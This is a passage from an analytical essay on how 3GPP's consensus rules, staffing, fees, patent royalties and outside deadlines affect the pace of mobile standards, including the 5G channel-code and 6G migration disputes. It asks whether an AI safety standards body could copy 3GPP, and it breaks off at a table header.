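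This saves time and fits the half of the definition that requires an absence of opposition. It is harder to reconcile with the other half, which requires an effort to take everyone's views into account. In two weeks, a company with one delegate may miss a bad proposal that a company with thirty would probably notice. The manual recommends weekly status reports and clear subject lines to help people keep up.

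### Regional options

3GPP includes national and regional regulatory requirements as options without debate, so some disagreements never reach the chair. Article 3 of the *Working Procedures* contains this rule, which 3GPP added in 2006 to record an earlier decision of the Project Co-ordination Group.

Suppose one country requires phones to transmit at lower power near a band that its emergency services use. Without Article 3, companies from elsewhere might resist the extra cost, and the country's own companies could not compromise because the requirement is law. A vote would make little sense, since a vote against the requirement would not change the law. Article 3 takes the requirement out of the negotiation, and makers that do not sell in that country can leave the option out.

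The rule works only when members can keep the national requirement separate. In 2014, the European regulators' association CEPT asked for harmonised limits across Europe and other regions on stray emissions from phones in the 700 MHz band. A single limit for everyone is not a regional option, and the working group needed a working agreement to proceed despite opposition from a small minority. A year later, another working agreement followed the spirit of Article 3 more closely by defining one wide operating band for unlicensed spectrum around 5 GHz and letting 3GPP add sub-bands to reflect particular regulations.

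### Comparison with ISO and the IETF

At ISO, national bodies vote on each draft standard. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that take part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. These thresholds are close to 3GPP's 71%, but ISO members expect a ballot after a committee has tried to reach consensus, whereas 3GPP members expect to avoid one.

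The IETF does not vote. Its chairs look for "rough consensus", which *What the Spec* describes as a judgment about whether the group has heard, understood and answered each objection. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, because people would treat a count of raised hands as a vote. One person with an unanswered technical objection can hold up a group, but twenty people who merely dislike a design cannot.

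When 3GPP cannot reach consensus, it can fall back on a ballot. Twenty companies that dislike a design can then defeat it without giving a reason if fewer than 49 vote for it. A single company with a good technical objection loses if it cannot persuade others, and the chair does not have to find that anyone has answered the objection.

Whether a working agreement counts as consensus depends on the definition. The footnote on 3GPP's list of working agreements defines consensus as the lack of sustained opposition, and by that standard no item on the list has consensus. The fuller definition counts only opposition from an "important part" of the interests concerned, so a very small minority might not prevent consensus. Some cases are hard to classify even under that definition. In 2011 and 2014, the list names only Qualcomm, one of the largest makers of phone chips, as objecting to requirements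 for phone transmitters, and it is hard to call Qualcomm unimportant on that subject. Qualcomm did not challenge either agreement, and both stood.

3GPP seems to work by consensus in the ISO sense, with a supermajority vote in reserve that it seldom uses. It does not work by consensus in the IETF sense. This mostly helps the argument about speed, because an AI safety body could copy the reserve vote and still claim to be a consensus body. But votes and working agreements are designed to handle a few holdouts. They help much less when the members split into large camps, as they have on at least two major questions.

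### The 5G channel codes

In 2016, 3GPP had to choose the channel codes for 5G, which add redundancy to each message so that the receiver can correct errors. The candidates were turbo codes, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes and polar codes. 3G and 4G already used turbo codes for data, and polar codes were the newest of the three. Huawei led support for polar codes, while Qualcomm and Samsung were among those backing LDPC. The companies had patent interests in the choice as well as technical preferences.

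The physical-layer working group split the decision into parts. In October 2016, at a meeting in Lisbon, it chose LDPC for large blocks of data in mobile broadband and left small blocks open to all three candidates. In November, in Reno, it extended LDPC to small blocks and chose polar codes for control information, the short messages that tell a phone when and how to send and receive. It left open the use of simpler codes for very short messages. The 5G radio study had begun about eight months before the Reno meeting.

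This division can be defended on technical grounds, since LDPC decoders can handle many bits in parallel, which suits large volumes of data, and polar codes perform well on short messages. It was also a convenient settlement because both main camps got something. These reasons may both have contributed, but the outcome alone cannot show how much each did.

Because of the split, every 5G phone and base station needs decoders for both families. But each function has only one code, so a phone and a base station never have to check which code the other supports. IEEE ComSoc reported a plan to reuse most of these codes in 6G. This is some evidence that the compromise was technically sound, although keeping a code that chip makers already know how to build would be attractive even if it were second best.

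3GPP was able to settle a commercially important dispute in under a year. The problem had two distinct parts and the members could give one to each side, though not every dispute can be divided this way.

### Moving from 5G to 6G

Operators will have to run 5G and 6G side by side for years, and 3GPP has to specify how. One candidate is multi-RAT (radio access technology) spectrum sharing, or MRSS, in which a single carrier serves both 5G and 6G phones and the network divides its capacity between them as demand changes. Operators did something similar when they moved from 4G to 5G, but the sharing used up capacity. According to TeckNexus, 3GPP has been studying how to make sharing far less wasteful. A parallel study examines whether standalone 6G could manage without sharing by combining several carriers for each phone. Another candidate is dual connectivity, in which a phone keeps 5G and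 6G connections at the same time.

Depending on the choice, operators can keep using more or less of their 5G equipment. The June 2026 plenaries ended without a decision, although operators had wanted one for more than a year.

The September plenary in Madrid did not settle it either. Muñoz (2026) reported in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo* that the members, with European manufacturers and Huawei on opposite sides, kept several alternatives open and postponed the decision until the December plenary in Boston. The question was still undecided on 5 December, two days before that meeting was due to open. The operators' association NGMN had again issued guidance on migration that week, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… T-Systems, SK Telecom, NGMN* (2026).

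The voting rules offer little help in a dispute between several of the largest equipment makers. A working agreement requires that only a small minority object, which probably would not be the case. The chair could call a vote, but each option would need 71%. If neither side gave way, every option could fail and the meeting would end without a decision.

Some of the delay may be reasonable. NGMN wants MRSS as the baseline, but shortly before the Madrid meeting NGMN (2026) said that 3GPP still needed more evidence on the efficiency, performance, feasibility and hardware requirements of MRSS. A vote in September would have come before that evidence. Muñoz reports that the disagreement has so far not affected the industry's target of about 2030 for commercial 6G. The programme also has some slack, because the main study of the 6G radio runs until June 2027, according to Microwave Journal.

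But postponed decisions accumulate. In October, Tomás (2026) reported in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that 3GPP was also still considering whether to build AI into the core network's existing functions, support it through a separate AI domain, or move to an architecture based more on AI agents. Any one of these questions can wait a few months without delaying the final date, but they cannot all wait until the same plenary, because the groups that write the detailed protocols need the answers first.

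### Buying agreement with options and delay

One objection to treating 3GPP as a model is that its members avoid hard choices. When two camps cannot agree, 3GPP can specify both designs as options or postpone the decision to a later release, and still appear to be on schedule. For example, in 2019 a group disagreed about a procedure for temporarily regrouping users. Twelve companies wanted to remove it from Release 16 because work on its security had stalled, and two objected. The chair declared a working agreement to remove it, and the group moved it to Release 17 as a compromise, to allow more time for a solution.

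Operators make the same complaint about 5G on a larger scale. NGMN's *6G Architecture and Migration Options* (2026) blames too many options and late agreement on migration for slower launches, divergent networks and partial solutions that operators later had to upgrade at significant cost. If that is right, some of the time 3GPP saved in meetings was lost during deployment, and the release schedule does not show that delay.

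Adding options to a standard can leave some phones and networks unable to work together. Suppose 3GPP specifies three migration paths, and phone makers and operators may each support any one, two or all three. Each side then has seven possible selections, which makes 49 pairings of phone and network, and in 12 of them the two have no path in common. If 3GPP specified only one path, the only possible pairing would work.

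The market can eliminate options in a standard that customers do not want, since nobody has to build them. Release 15 specified several ways of combining 4G and 5G radio and core networks, but most operators used only 5G radio attached to an existing 4G core or fully standalone 5G. The unused options did not stop 5G from spreading. Specifying more than one design can even be sensible when nobody yet knows which will work best, since a committee that picks early may pick badly.

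This reply is partly right. The market did choose, and a body that had insisted on a single path might still have been arguing. But eliminating the other options takes time and money. Makers have to guess which options will survive, and an operator that guesses wrong has already bought the equipment. TeleSemana's *La 6G entra en la hora de las decisiones* (2026) points out that flexibility in the specification becomes complexity for whoever runs the network, and that 3GPP depends heavily on written contributions, which favours companies with large research departments. The members best placed to add an option therefore often won't bear most of its cost.

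For 6G, the operators want 3GPP itself to eliminate more of the options. NGMN's *6G Updated Key Messages* (2026) asked the September plenary to converge early on one main migration path, with MRSS as the baseline. As TeleSemana explains the proposal, anyone who wants an additional path should have to show that it meets a need MRSS cannot, and that its value justifies the added complexity. 3GPP's members have also adopted a "lean and streamlined" working principle for 6G, meant to avoid having too many options, as 5G did. Before the June plenary, 6GWorld's *6G in Dalian* asked whether the principle would restrain anyone, or whether members would cite it and still vote for the complexity they preferred. Two plenaries have now passed without testing the principle on migration, because the members have not yet narrowed the list of paths.

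## The people and work behind each release

The argument's third premise is that identifiable features of 3GPP cause its pace. One of these may be the amount of skilled labour its members supply. If labour explains much of the pace, an AI safety body that copied 3GPP's rules and timetable could still be slow because it had too few people.

### How many people, and for how long

3GPP counted 124 meetings and 20,323 delegate registrations in 2024. Its *Calendar of Meetings* gives 176 meetings and 27,000 registrations for 2025. Somebody who goes to ten meetings is counted ten times, so the number of individuals is much smaller. Attendance is highest in the weeks when many working groups meet in one place. About 1,500 experts came to Dallas in November 2025, according to 3GPP (2025). TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* (2025) reported that more than 1,500 people attended the radio groups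 alone in Bengaluru that August.

Plenaries are smaller but handle many documents. WhatTheSpec's *Inside one plenary* covers the Service and System Aspects plenary in Singapore in June 2026, one of three that shared about 590 delegates that week. It lasted three and a half days. 
In all, 568 people registered, 110 of them to attend online, and 365 checked in. The meeting's 346 documents contained 689 change requests to 114 specifications, including requests submitted singly. The plenary approved 30 new work and study items and 26 specifications and reports. It could move that fast because the working groups had already negotiated nearly all of the text.

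3GPP does not seem to publish an estimate of person-years, but a rough one is possible. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, collected 93,327 attendance records from 825 working group meetings between 2005 and 2014. Assuming eight-hour days, they calculated that delegates had spent 3.45 million hours in those meetings. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 1,900 person-years. The average attendance lasted 37 hours. If that is still typical, the figure for 2025 is

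27,000 registrations × 37 hours ÷ 1,800 hours = 555 person-years.

This is probably too high, since some people register but don't attend. Only 64% of those registered for the Singapore plenary checked in, and applying that share to the whole year gives about 355 person-years. A range of 350 to 550 a year seems reasonable for time in meetings alone. That is very roughly 500 to 800 for each 18-month release interval. Companies also pay for travel, for reading other companies' proposals, and for the research and simulations behind their own, which may well cost more than the meetings.

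### The permanent support team

ETSI hosts 3GPP's support team, the Mobile Competence Centre, in the south of France. The team had eighteen members in 2020, according to 3GPP's *New Direction for the Mobile Competence Centre*. An older page, ETSI's *Support for 3GPP*, puts the number at more than 25, but the team it describes also served several ETSI committees outside 3GPP.

3GPP's *Mobile Competence Centre* page lists a technical officer for each plenary and working group, with some officers covering two or three. The officers keep meetings running smoothly, coordinate the groups, maintain the work plan and produce the published specifications. Issam Toufik, who heads the team, calls them the "guardians" of the working procedures. Alain Sultan, who coordinates the content and calendar of each release, has been on the team since 1999 and created the work plan that delegates use to track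 progress. Partner bodies also lend staff, and one officer is on secondment from CCSA in China.

By the estimate above, the secretariat's eighteen people supply only 3% to 5% of the labour in the meeting rooms. A new body could probably afford a secretariat of that size, but it would find the rest of the labour much harder to pay for. In 3GPP, the members pay for it because they want something from the result. The main exception is testing, for which a separate task force of around 20 experts writes specifications that the radio groups need.

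### Work in and between meetings

Member companies submit their documents, called contributions, before a working group meets, and 3GPP makes them public. Baron and colleagues describe what normally happens next:

1. Delegates read the contributions that concern them and prepare comments.
2. The chair schedules the contributions, and each author presents one to the room.
3. Any delegate may object.
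4. If somebody does, the author works out a revision with the objector and submits it again, sometimes several times.

A single specification can take hundreds of contributions. Much of the bargaining happens in step 4, outside the formal session.

Meeting time limits how much of this a group can do. SA2, the group responsible for the core network's architecture, plans its work in time units. Its chair, Andy Bennett of Samsung, explained the system in 3GPP's June 2025 newsletter. A time unit is one session in one of three parallel streams, and each meeting has 36 units from Monday to Wednesday. For the rest of the week, the group works only on revisions of documents it has already opened. SA2 planned nine meetings between March 2025 and the stage 2 freeze of Release 20, a total of 324 units.

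| Use of SA2's time, March 2025 to September 2026 | Time units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New studies and features for Release 20 | 156 | 48% |
| Corrections to Release 19 | 62 | 19% |
| Corrections to earlier releases | 29 | 9% |
| Buffer | 77 | 24% |

Anyone proposing a project has to estimate how many time units it needs, and the plenary cuts or rejects projects until the total fits the time available. 3GPP's *Focus on Iteration and Flexibility*, a 2022 newsletter article, argues that the shortage of time makes companies look for common ground, because a proposal that serves several industries has a better chance. SA2 also leaves almost a quarter of its time unassigned, which may help it stay on schedule because it can absorb some disputes without moving the freeze date.

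This suggests that extra people mostly help 3GPP cover more features at once, because it can open another stream or working group. 3GPP cannot easily use them to get one feature through its successive stages faster. If Samsung sends ten more engineers to SA2, the group still has 36 units per meeting.

Delegates therefore move what they can out of the sessions. SA2 uses drafting sessions, conference calls and moderated discussions by email or in an online tool. To prepare for 6G in 2025, for example, the group held a workshop in March and then invited companies to list the topics they wanted. In April it debated a summary of their answers, and it used the resulting document for a moderated discussion before the May meeting, where it aimed to agree a study proposal for the June plenary. The rapporteur or moderator of such a discussion works for a member company and has to summarise rivals'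 positions fairly enough that they accept the summary.

Sometimes a group accepts a direction before reviewing the final text. The 6GWorld account of the May 2026 meetings mentions several such decisions, which delegates call "agreed unseen". This saves meeting time but can postpone disagreements over wording.

### Who writes the proposals

The attendance figures above are part of a larger database. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron and Gupta, 2018), the published version, covers membership, attendance, chairs, work items, contributions and votes. The 2015 working paper also describes the change requests and specifications and reports the counts in detail.

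Two of the working paper's three authors, Kirti Gupta and Brandon Roberts, worked at Qualcomm, a chip maker that also licenses patents on mobile technology. Anyone can check the raw counts, which come from 3GPP's public files, but the interpretation needs more care. For instance, the paper answers the complaint that mobile standards contain too many patents by pointing out how large the standards are, which suits Qualcomm. It also concludes that 3GPP selects contributions openly and on technical merit. The records show that the process is open, but they cannot show that the best design won.

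Of the 492 firms that attended a meeting, nine submitted 60% of all contributions, and 161 submitted none. The ten most active firms wrote 47% of the documents in the group that sets service requirements and 79% in one of the core network protocol groups. Support for work items was similarly concentrated. 3GPP requires four supporters for each item, and the average item had nearly ten, but ten companies accounted for 58% of all the listed support.

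The database also has the outcome of 301,316 contributions to the radio, system and core network groups.

| Outcome at the meeting | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 81,527 | 27% |
| Sent back for revision | 73,601 | 24% |
| Noted for information | 63,045 | 21% |
| Not treated, usually for lack of time | 44,610 | 15% |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 21,260 | 7% |
| No decision recorded | 17,273 | 6% |

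Baron and colleagues' conclusion that fewer than a third of proposals make their way into the standard seems too pessimistic. Many contributions are discussion papers or letters between groups, which nobody expects to become specification text. A document can also be revised and succeed under a new number. Groups approved 79% of the contributions that they either approved or dropped. That figure leaves out proposals that a group repeatedly noted or never reached, which may amount to rejection.

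Change requests have a similarly high success rate at the plenary stage, for which the database covers 1994 to 2012. The plenaries agreed to 52% of them, sent 28% back for revision and rejected only 2%. Of the requests, 58% were essential corrections, another 18% carried over a correction from an earlier release, and only 16% added a feature. So most of the change requests, at least, repaired text that 3GPP had already approved.

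These company figures are more than a decade old, and newer ones are hard to find for free. ABI Research's *3GPP Contribution and Rapporteur Analytics Market Data Overview* (2024) ranks the top ten companies by approved contributions in each working group. It sells for $1,950 or more, which suggests that companies care about their rank. The June 2025 newsletter lists the 18 chairs of plenaries and working groups, who came from thirteen organisations. Huawei and Samsung had three each, InterDigital had two, and ten others had one each. If document writing is still as concentrated as it was before 2014, chairs are spread more widely across organisations than the writing is.

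### Alliances outside 3GPP

Many firms negotiate before a proposal reaches 3GPP. They join industry consortia, which are smaller groups that promote or develop a particular technology, and the most active firms belong to dozens. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) explains that joining a consortium might help a firm because it can find allies there, settle the main trade-offs with them and bring a more polished text to 3GPP.

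That study found that firms with more connections through such groups had more influence in 3GPP. But it compared firms at a single point in time, so it could not show whether the connections caused the influence. A large standards department might give a firm both.

Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, dealt with this problem by following firms over time and using two natural experiments, the merger of a consortium and the entry of Asian firms. These events changed firms' connections for reasons that probably had little to do with the firms' own plans in 3GPP, so later changes in their activity are better evidence that connections affect it. The results suggest that taking part in consortia increases a firm's contributions to new 3GPP specifications, and that the connections it makes there help it get change requests to existing specifications approved.

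Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, add that the influence may also work in the opposite direction, with firms contributing to 3GPP partly to improve their position in the network of cooperating firms. As Baron and colleagues note, both papers use attendance data from 2000 to 2003, when 3GPP was young and the industry had different leaders.

Neither of Leiponen's studies measured speed, but the 2005 paper argues that negotiating beforehand would make 3GPP's own decisions faster. If so, some of the time needed to reach agreement is spent in consortia before 3GPP opens a work item, and lead times counted from 3GPP's records are too short. The paper also warns that a proposal may arrive so complete that outsiders cannot reopen it.

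### The pandemic and Release 17

In 2020 the pandemic forced 3GPP to hold all its meetings online, which makes the period a kind of natural experiment in working without face-to-face negotiation. Delegates argued by email instead, and the busiest groups could exchange more than 1,000 emails a day at their peak. That December the chairs said delegates needed more time to consolidate their work "comfortably and accurately". The plenaries then postponed Release 17's protocol freeze to March 2022 and its code freeze to June 2022.

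The 3GPP announcement does not give the dates that these replaced, so it does not show how long the delay was. The intervals between releases offer limited evidence. Release 17 ended 23 months after Release 16, and Release 18, which 3GPP completed mostly after physical meetings had resumed, took another 24. If online meetings had been the main reason for the long interval, Release 18 should have taken less time. But without the pandemic, 3GPP might have finished Release 17 in well under 23 months, and Release 18 might have been slow for other reasons.

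3GPP based the new schedule on the assumption that physical meetings would return in the second half of 2021, but they returned later. 3GPP's 2022 timeline marks the December 2021 and March 2022 plenaries as electronic, and Mittal (2022), in *3GPP Update*, lists the June 2022 plenaries in Budapest. So the members froze the functions of an entire release online and still met the planned date.

This is good evidence that a large group of rivals can reach consensus without sharing a room. The chairs' request for more time suggests that it is slower, or at least more tiring. Several things make the size of the effect hard to judge:

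- Delegates were also coping with isolation, local restrictions and calls across time zones. Those would have slowed them even if email were as good as a meeting.
- The members had approved the content of Release 17 before the pandemic, so they had already done much of the bargaining over its scope.
- Many delegates had worked together for years. A new body that met only online would have to build those relationships first.
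- By May 2022, according to 3GPP's newsletter, global political developments had also made cooperation more complicated.

3GPP went back to physical meetings once it could, though they are expensive. A list of cost-saving ideas in 3GPP (2003) included delaying Release 6, doing more work electronically and cutting the plenaries from four a year to three, but there are still four. Members who pay for this much travel presumably think meeting in person helps, but it also gives companies with large travel budgets an advantage.

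### What it costs to take part

Fees are a small part of the cost. ETSI's *3GPP Face-to-Face Meetings Funding fees 2025* sets an extra charge for members that join through ETSI. One delegate at one meeting counts as one participation.

| Participations in a year | Fee | Fee per participation at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | €900 | €300 |
| 4 to 10 | €3,000 | €300 |
| 31 to 50 | €22,470 | €449 |
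| 51 to 100 | €31,460 | €315 |
| 601 to 700 | €109,350 | €156 |
| 901 to 1,000 | €221,700 | €222 |

A small company that sends one engineer to every meeting of one working group and its plenary in 2026 would usually have to cover six working group meetings and four plenaries. The fees would be €3,000 at the 2025 rate, but the engineer would be away for ten weeks, and the plenaries alone would take them to Fukuoka, Singapore, Madrid and Boston. Many working groups meet in the same week, so covering all fifteen would take a team. The fee scale is hardest on middle-sized participants. A company with 50 participations pays nearly three times as much for each as one with 700.

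### Does heavy staffing shut people out?

One objection to 3GPP as a model is that a process this demanding excludes small firms, civil society and poorer countries. The concentration of contributions and the list of members are both consistent with that. In 2014 members had headquarters in 37 countries, but more than half were based in five rich ones (the United States, France, Britain, Germany and Japan). By 2024 the number of countries had risen only to 41. Mittal's figures for early 2022, which appear to count Indian participation, show 345 participants and 214 contributions across 37 meetings, or about nine people and six documents per meeting. There are barriers besides money. According to ARIB's *3GPP PCG#56/OP#55会合概要報告* (2026), 3GPP's coordination group discussed regional problems such as getting visas at its May 2026 meeting, and asked another group to examine proposals for two-way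 remote meetings.

The usual reply is that silent members are not necessarily excluded. Leiponen (2005) concludes that most members do not come to influence the standard. They probably come to learn where the technology is going, and they benefit as long as the industry agrees on something. Not all active participants sell equipment. The FirstNet Authority represents American emergency services, and in 2025 a delegate from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, chaired the group that writes service requirements.

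This reply works fairly well for a small firm that only needs its products to connect. It is much weaker for people who want a different standard, because they need enough staff to follow the work and answer the large companies' proposals. FirstNet, a federal agency, has a budget for this, but a consumer group or a regulator from a poor country would often have to choose one working group and ignore the rest.

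### Does the volume of documents slow 3GPP down?

Between 2005 and 2009, the number of contributions in Baron and colleagues' data grew from about 14,000 a year to 50,500, while hours in meetings grew by less than 75%. By 2009, delegates had about half as much meeting time per document. The 15% of contributions that groups never treated are another sign of overload. Large companies can also submit more documents than anyone can read, and each document takes up some of the other delegates' time.

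In 2009, 3GPP was publishing its first 4G release. The large number of documents that year may have resulted from the amount of work, and it did not prevent 3GPP from producing a new generation. Some of the documents were corrections, which improve the specifications.

3GPP treats its own growth as a problem worth studying. Bertenyi's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for the January meeting of a group on efficiency includes the effects of 3GPP's increased size, its consensus culture and unnecessary options. ARIB reports that the group was still discussing remedies in May. In *Discussion on Avoiding unnecessary options Culture*, CCSA blames excessive specifications for slow time to market. But in *Principles for discussion on 3GPP’s increased Size* (2026), CCSA calls the organisation's size a sign of success and says it should keep attracting companies and have enough capacity for their needs.

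CCSA also asks 3GPP to organise sessions to suit both large and small delegations. That will be difficult, because the obvious way to handle more documents is to run more sessions at once. SA2 already runs three at once, so a company with one delegate misses two.

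## Why rival firms want a common mobile standard soon

3GPP's members pay for several hundred person-years of meetings a year because they want something from the result, but this does not explain why they settle their disputes. A firm whose rival's design is ahead could keep objecting, and in a war of attrition the dispute ends only when one side would lose more by waiting than by conceding. The third premise therefore depends partly on why delay hurts firms in mobile telecoms. Possible reasons are the need for compatibility, the sales that firms lose before a specification is stable, patent royalties, and dates that outside bodies set.

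### Network effects

A phone is more useful when more networks support it, and as more people buy compatible phones, operators have more reason to build those networks. Economists call this a network effect. It keeps an established standard in place without enforcement. But as Simcoe notes, it also makes a new standard hard to establish, because firms and users often wait to see whether it will succeed. A committee can end that wait by showing everyone what the others are likely to build.

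A phone only has to work with the networks its owner uses, which weakens the need for compatibility. In the 2000s the United States, China, Japan and South Korea all had networks from two incompatible families, and their customers could still make calls. Phone makers could also support both families in one handset. Farrell and Simcoe include converters and "multi-homing", the use of several systems side by side, among the ways to achieve compatibility without a single standard.

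A single worldwide standard makes roaming easier, and it makes equipment cheaper because factories can make more of each product. These are good reasons to agree eventually, but they don't make agreement urgent, because everyone can still connect through the previous generation while the committee argues.

### Sales that wait for the specification

A manufacturer can build prototypes before the standard is finished, but an operator is unlikely to buy thousands of base stations if the next standards meeting might change the signals the stations send. A stable specification opens the market to every supplier at once, including those whose designs were not adopted. AI companies, by contrast, can sell a model without any agreed safety standard.

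Suppose a firm will earn €50 million a month from the new generation whichever design wins, and a further €200 million in total if its own design wins. Holding out for a month would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 20% of €200 million, or €40 million, which is less than the €50 million it would lose from the delay, so the firm should give in.

Now suppose the firm earns €45 million a month from the old generation and would keep doing so until the new one arrives. Each month of delay then costs it only €5 million, so holding out is profitable for up to eight months. The pressure from lost sales therefore varies among members, and a company that sells a lot of 5G equipment may be in less of a hurry for 6G than one that sells little.

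Rosa's economic study of 3G and 4G, *Cooperation, Competition and Patents* (2020), assumes that firms can neither sell nor license anything until a whole release is complete. This assumption is too strict, because companies can implement some features early and do not wait for the last corrections. It is more accurate for the first release of a new generation than for later ones, which mostly extend a system already on sale.

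### Royalties under FRAND

A patent is standard-essential if nobody can implement the standard without using it. Its owner could wait until manufacturers had built their products around the standard and then demand a very high price, a problem known as hold-up. 3GPP's rules therefore require members to declare such patents and to offer licences to anyone interested on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

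The rules do not define a reasonable price, and courts often end up setting it. Firms usually license their whole portfolio. Two companies that both make products may instead sign a cross-licence that lets each use the other's patents without paying. Rosa cites an estimate by Alexander Galetovic and colleagues that royalties on standard-essential patents totalled about $14 billion in 2016, roughly 3% of the cost of making a smartphone.

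Royalties matter most to participants that sell no equipment. InterDigital, some universities and some research institutes take part in 3GPP mainly as licensors, and without royalties they would have little reason to pay for engineers. Royalties also give patent holders a reason to finish a standard quickly, because a patent lasts only about twenty years and earns little until companies implement the standard.

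FRAND probably also saves time by letting delegates choose a technology before they agree on its price. The owner has promised a licence, so the parties can argue about the amount later. Some of the conflict then moves from the committee to the courts, where it no longer delays the release.

### Deadlines from outside

The ITU, which calls 6G IMT-2030, will accept proposals for the radio technology from February 2027. The final deadline is twelve days before a meeting in February 2029, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ITU-R WP 5D Timeline for submission, evaluation process & consensus building*. 3GPP plans to freeze the detailed protocols in December 2028, about two months before that deadline, and the code in March 2029, shortly after it.

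The later code freeze need not be a problem. *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines vs 6G specs*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, explains that the ITU doesn't need the full specifications until mid-2030. 3GPP could therefore finish the code about a year late and still deliver the complete text on time. The deadline for a credible proposal is stricter.

Countries agree at the ITU's World Radiocommunication Conference on which frequencies to identify for mobile use, and ITU's *WP 5D timeline for IMT-2030* shows one conference in 2023 and the next in 2027. If the industry doesn't have a convincing case for 6G bands at the 2027 conference in Shanghai, it may have to wait about four years for another chance. Countries can also act alone, and the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog criticises the American regulator, the FCC, for planning 6G auctions before the conference has identified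 any bands.

Pressure from operators' purchasing plans is harder to measure because the plans are mostly private, though the industry's target of commercial service in about 2030 gives suppliers a rough date. Operators also have concerns besides speed. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* reports that they are still weighing whether the 6G core network should extend the 5G core or start from a cleaner design. The choice affects what a migration would cost them.

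These dates explain the timing of a new generation much better than that of ordinary releases. The ITU starts a process like IMT-2030 about once a decade, yet 3GPP finished Releases 18 and 19, which only extended 5G, at its usual intervals. When the pandemic led 3GPP to postpone Release 17, companies kept building 5G networks. Many of 3GPP's members also take part in the ITU's work, so the outside deadlines are not entirely external.

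### Rosa's study of 3G and 4G

Rosa (2023), in a revised version of *Cooperation and Competition*, tried to measure how much members' effort speeds up 3GPP's work and how much of that effort depends on patents. The data cover nine releases, from Release 99 to Release 11. About 280 firms contributed to them, but most wrote very little, so Rosa kept only the 35 that ranked among the fifteen most active in at least one year. Northwestern University built the database with Qualcomm and two data companies.

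The unit of analysis is one specification in one release. In the 2020 version, an average of six firms worked on each, submitting 65 contributions over 692 days. Rosa counts the days from the first contribution to the date by which 90% of contributions had arrived, and measures effort by the number of contributions.

A 10% rise in one firm's contributions is associated with nearly 2% less development time, with diminishing returns. The calculation compares each specification across releases and allows for differences between those releases. Contributions also seem to help more when the firms have similar technical knowledge, which Rosa measures by comparing their patents across 15 technical classes. For the most similar fifth, the same 10% rise is associated with a further 0.2% reduction. For the least similar fifth, the further reduction is 0.075%, which is not clearly different from zero.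 Engineers who share a technical vocabulary may find it easier to coordinate.

But similar firms also compete for the same patents. A firm whose partners are 1% more similar to it ends up with 1.3% fewer essential patents. Firms contribute most in groups of moderate similarity, which suggests that the prospect of patents draws some engineers away from the groups where they would speed up the work most.

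The causation behind the 2% could run backwards, because firms may write more when a deadline is near. The 2023 version addresses this by predicting each firm's contributions from the number of patents it held the year before it joined the group, which a later deadline could not have influenced. The estimate rises slightly, to about 2.5% less time for 10% more contributions. But the method works only if a large patent portfolio has no other effect on speed, and a firm with many patents may also have more experience or more to fight over.

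The other problem is that Rosa divides the number of days a specification takes by the number of technical goals it serves. Suppose a specification takes 700 days in each of two releases. In the earlier release it serves 5 goals and attracts 50 contributions, and in the later one 10 goals and 100 contributions. The time per goal falls from 140 days to 70, so the extra contributions appear to have halved it, although the calendar time did not change. Dividing by goals could therefore account for part of the measured effect.

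#### The model behind the one-year delay

Rosa then built a structural model, meaning a set of equations for firms' decisions with values estimated from the data. Each firm first decides which groups to join and then how much to contribute. Leaving out the fixed cost of joining, its profit from a specification is roughly

(M − T) × (a + r × n) − ½ × c × x²

where T is the time that the release takes and M is the time after which it would be worthless. The firm earns a from selling products and r from each of its n essential patents. It submits x contributions, and c determines how quickly their cost rises. Royalty-free licensing amounts to setting r to zero, so finishing early becomes worth less to every firm that licenses patents.

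The model rests on strong assumptions:

- Every contribution is equally useful, and essential patents do not differ in quality.
- Firms know one another's costs and expertise.
- Nobody earns anything from a release until all of it is finished.
- Progress on one specification does not affect the speed of another.
- A firm affects timing only through how much it contributes. It cannot hold out against a rival's design.

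In the estimates, licensing accounts for more than 20% of the profit that firms expected from 4G standardisation. For Qualcomm the model gives 60% to 66%, close to the 63% to 73% of profit that the company reported earning from licensing between 2010 and 2016. This comparison is a useful check on the model, but it covers only one company.

With royalty-free licensing, the average group in the simulation loses 7% of its firms, and contributions fall by 18%. Pure licensors almost disappear. Participation falls by 10% among makers of chips and network equipment and by 4% among phone makers, but does not change among operators. The first 4G release is delayed by about a year. But the 2023 version estimates that consumers would have paid 3% to 5% less for phones.

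The 2020 version gives the actual development time of that release as three years in one place and almost four in another. Later versions give almost three. The latest, *Cooperation and Competition* (Rosá, 2025), a working paper that the development bank CAF published in December 2025, repeats the estimate of almost one extra year.

That year comes from a simulation, and 3GPP has never tried royalty-free licensing. The departure of the pure licensors follows almost directly from the assumption that they have no other income. The model also has no freeze date fixed in advance. With fewer contributions, the real 3GPP might still have finished on time by postponing more features.

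Evidence from actual policy changes gives less support to the idea that royalties are necessary. Rosa cites a 2021 study by Simcoe and Qing Zhang of two other bodies, the World Wide Web Consortium and the IEEE. They found little evidence that changes in licensing policy drove patent licensors away or reduced innovation in the areas with most patents. Neither body specifies a whole mobile system, so the result may not apply to 3GPP. Rosa's study still makes it plausible that patent income pays for some of the engineering and that more engineering gets the standard finished sooner, but it does not establish that 3GPP would have been a year slower without royalties.

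### Simcoe's study of the IETF

At the IETF, commercial interest slowed agreement. In a 2012 study in the *American Economic Review*, Simcoe measures that interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a committee's mailing list with addresses ending in .com or .net, counted over the year before a proposal arrived.

Simcoe used the IETF's unendorsed documents as a control group because firms have little reason to fight over them, and they go through the same process as endorsed ones, often in the same committee. Comparing more and less commercial committees would not be enough, since the commercial ones might also have harder technical problems. Complexity or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document, while conflict should widen the gap between their completion times.

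The gap did widen. The main estimate, 7.8 days for each percentage point of private-sector participation, varies with the method but stays positive.

| Method | Extra days per percentage point |
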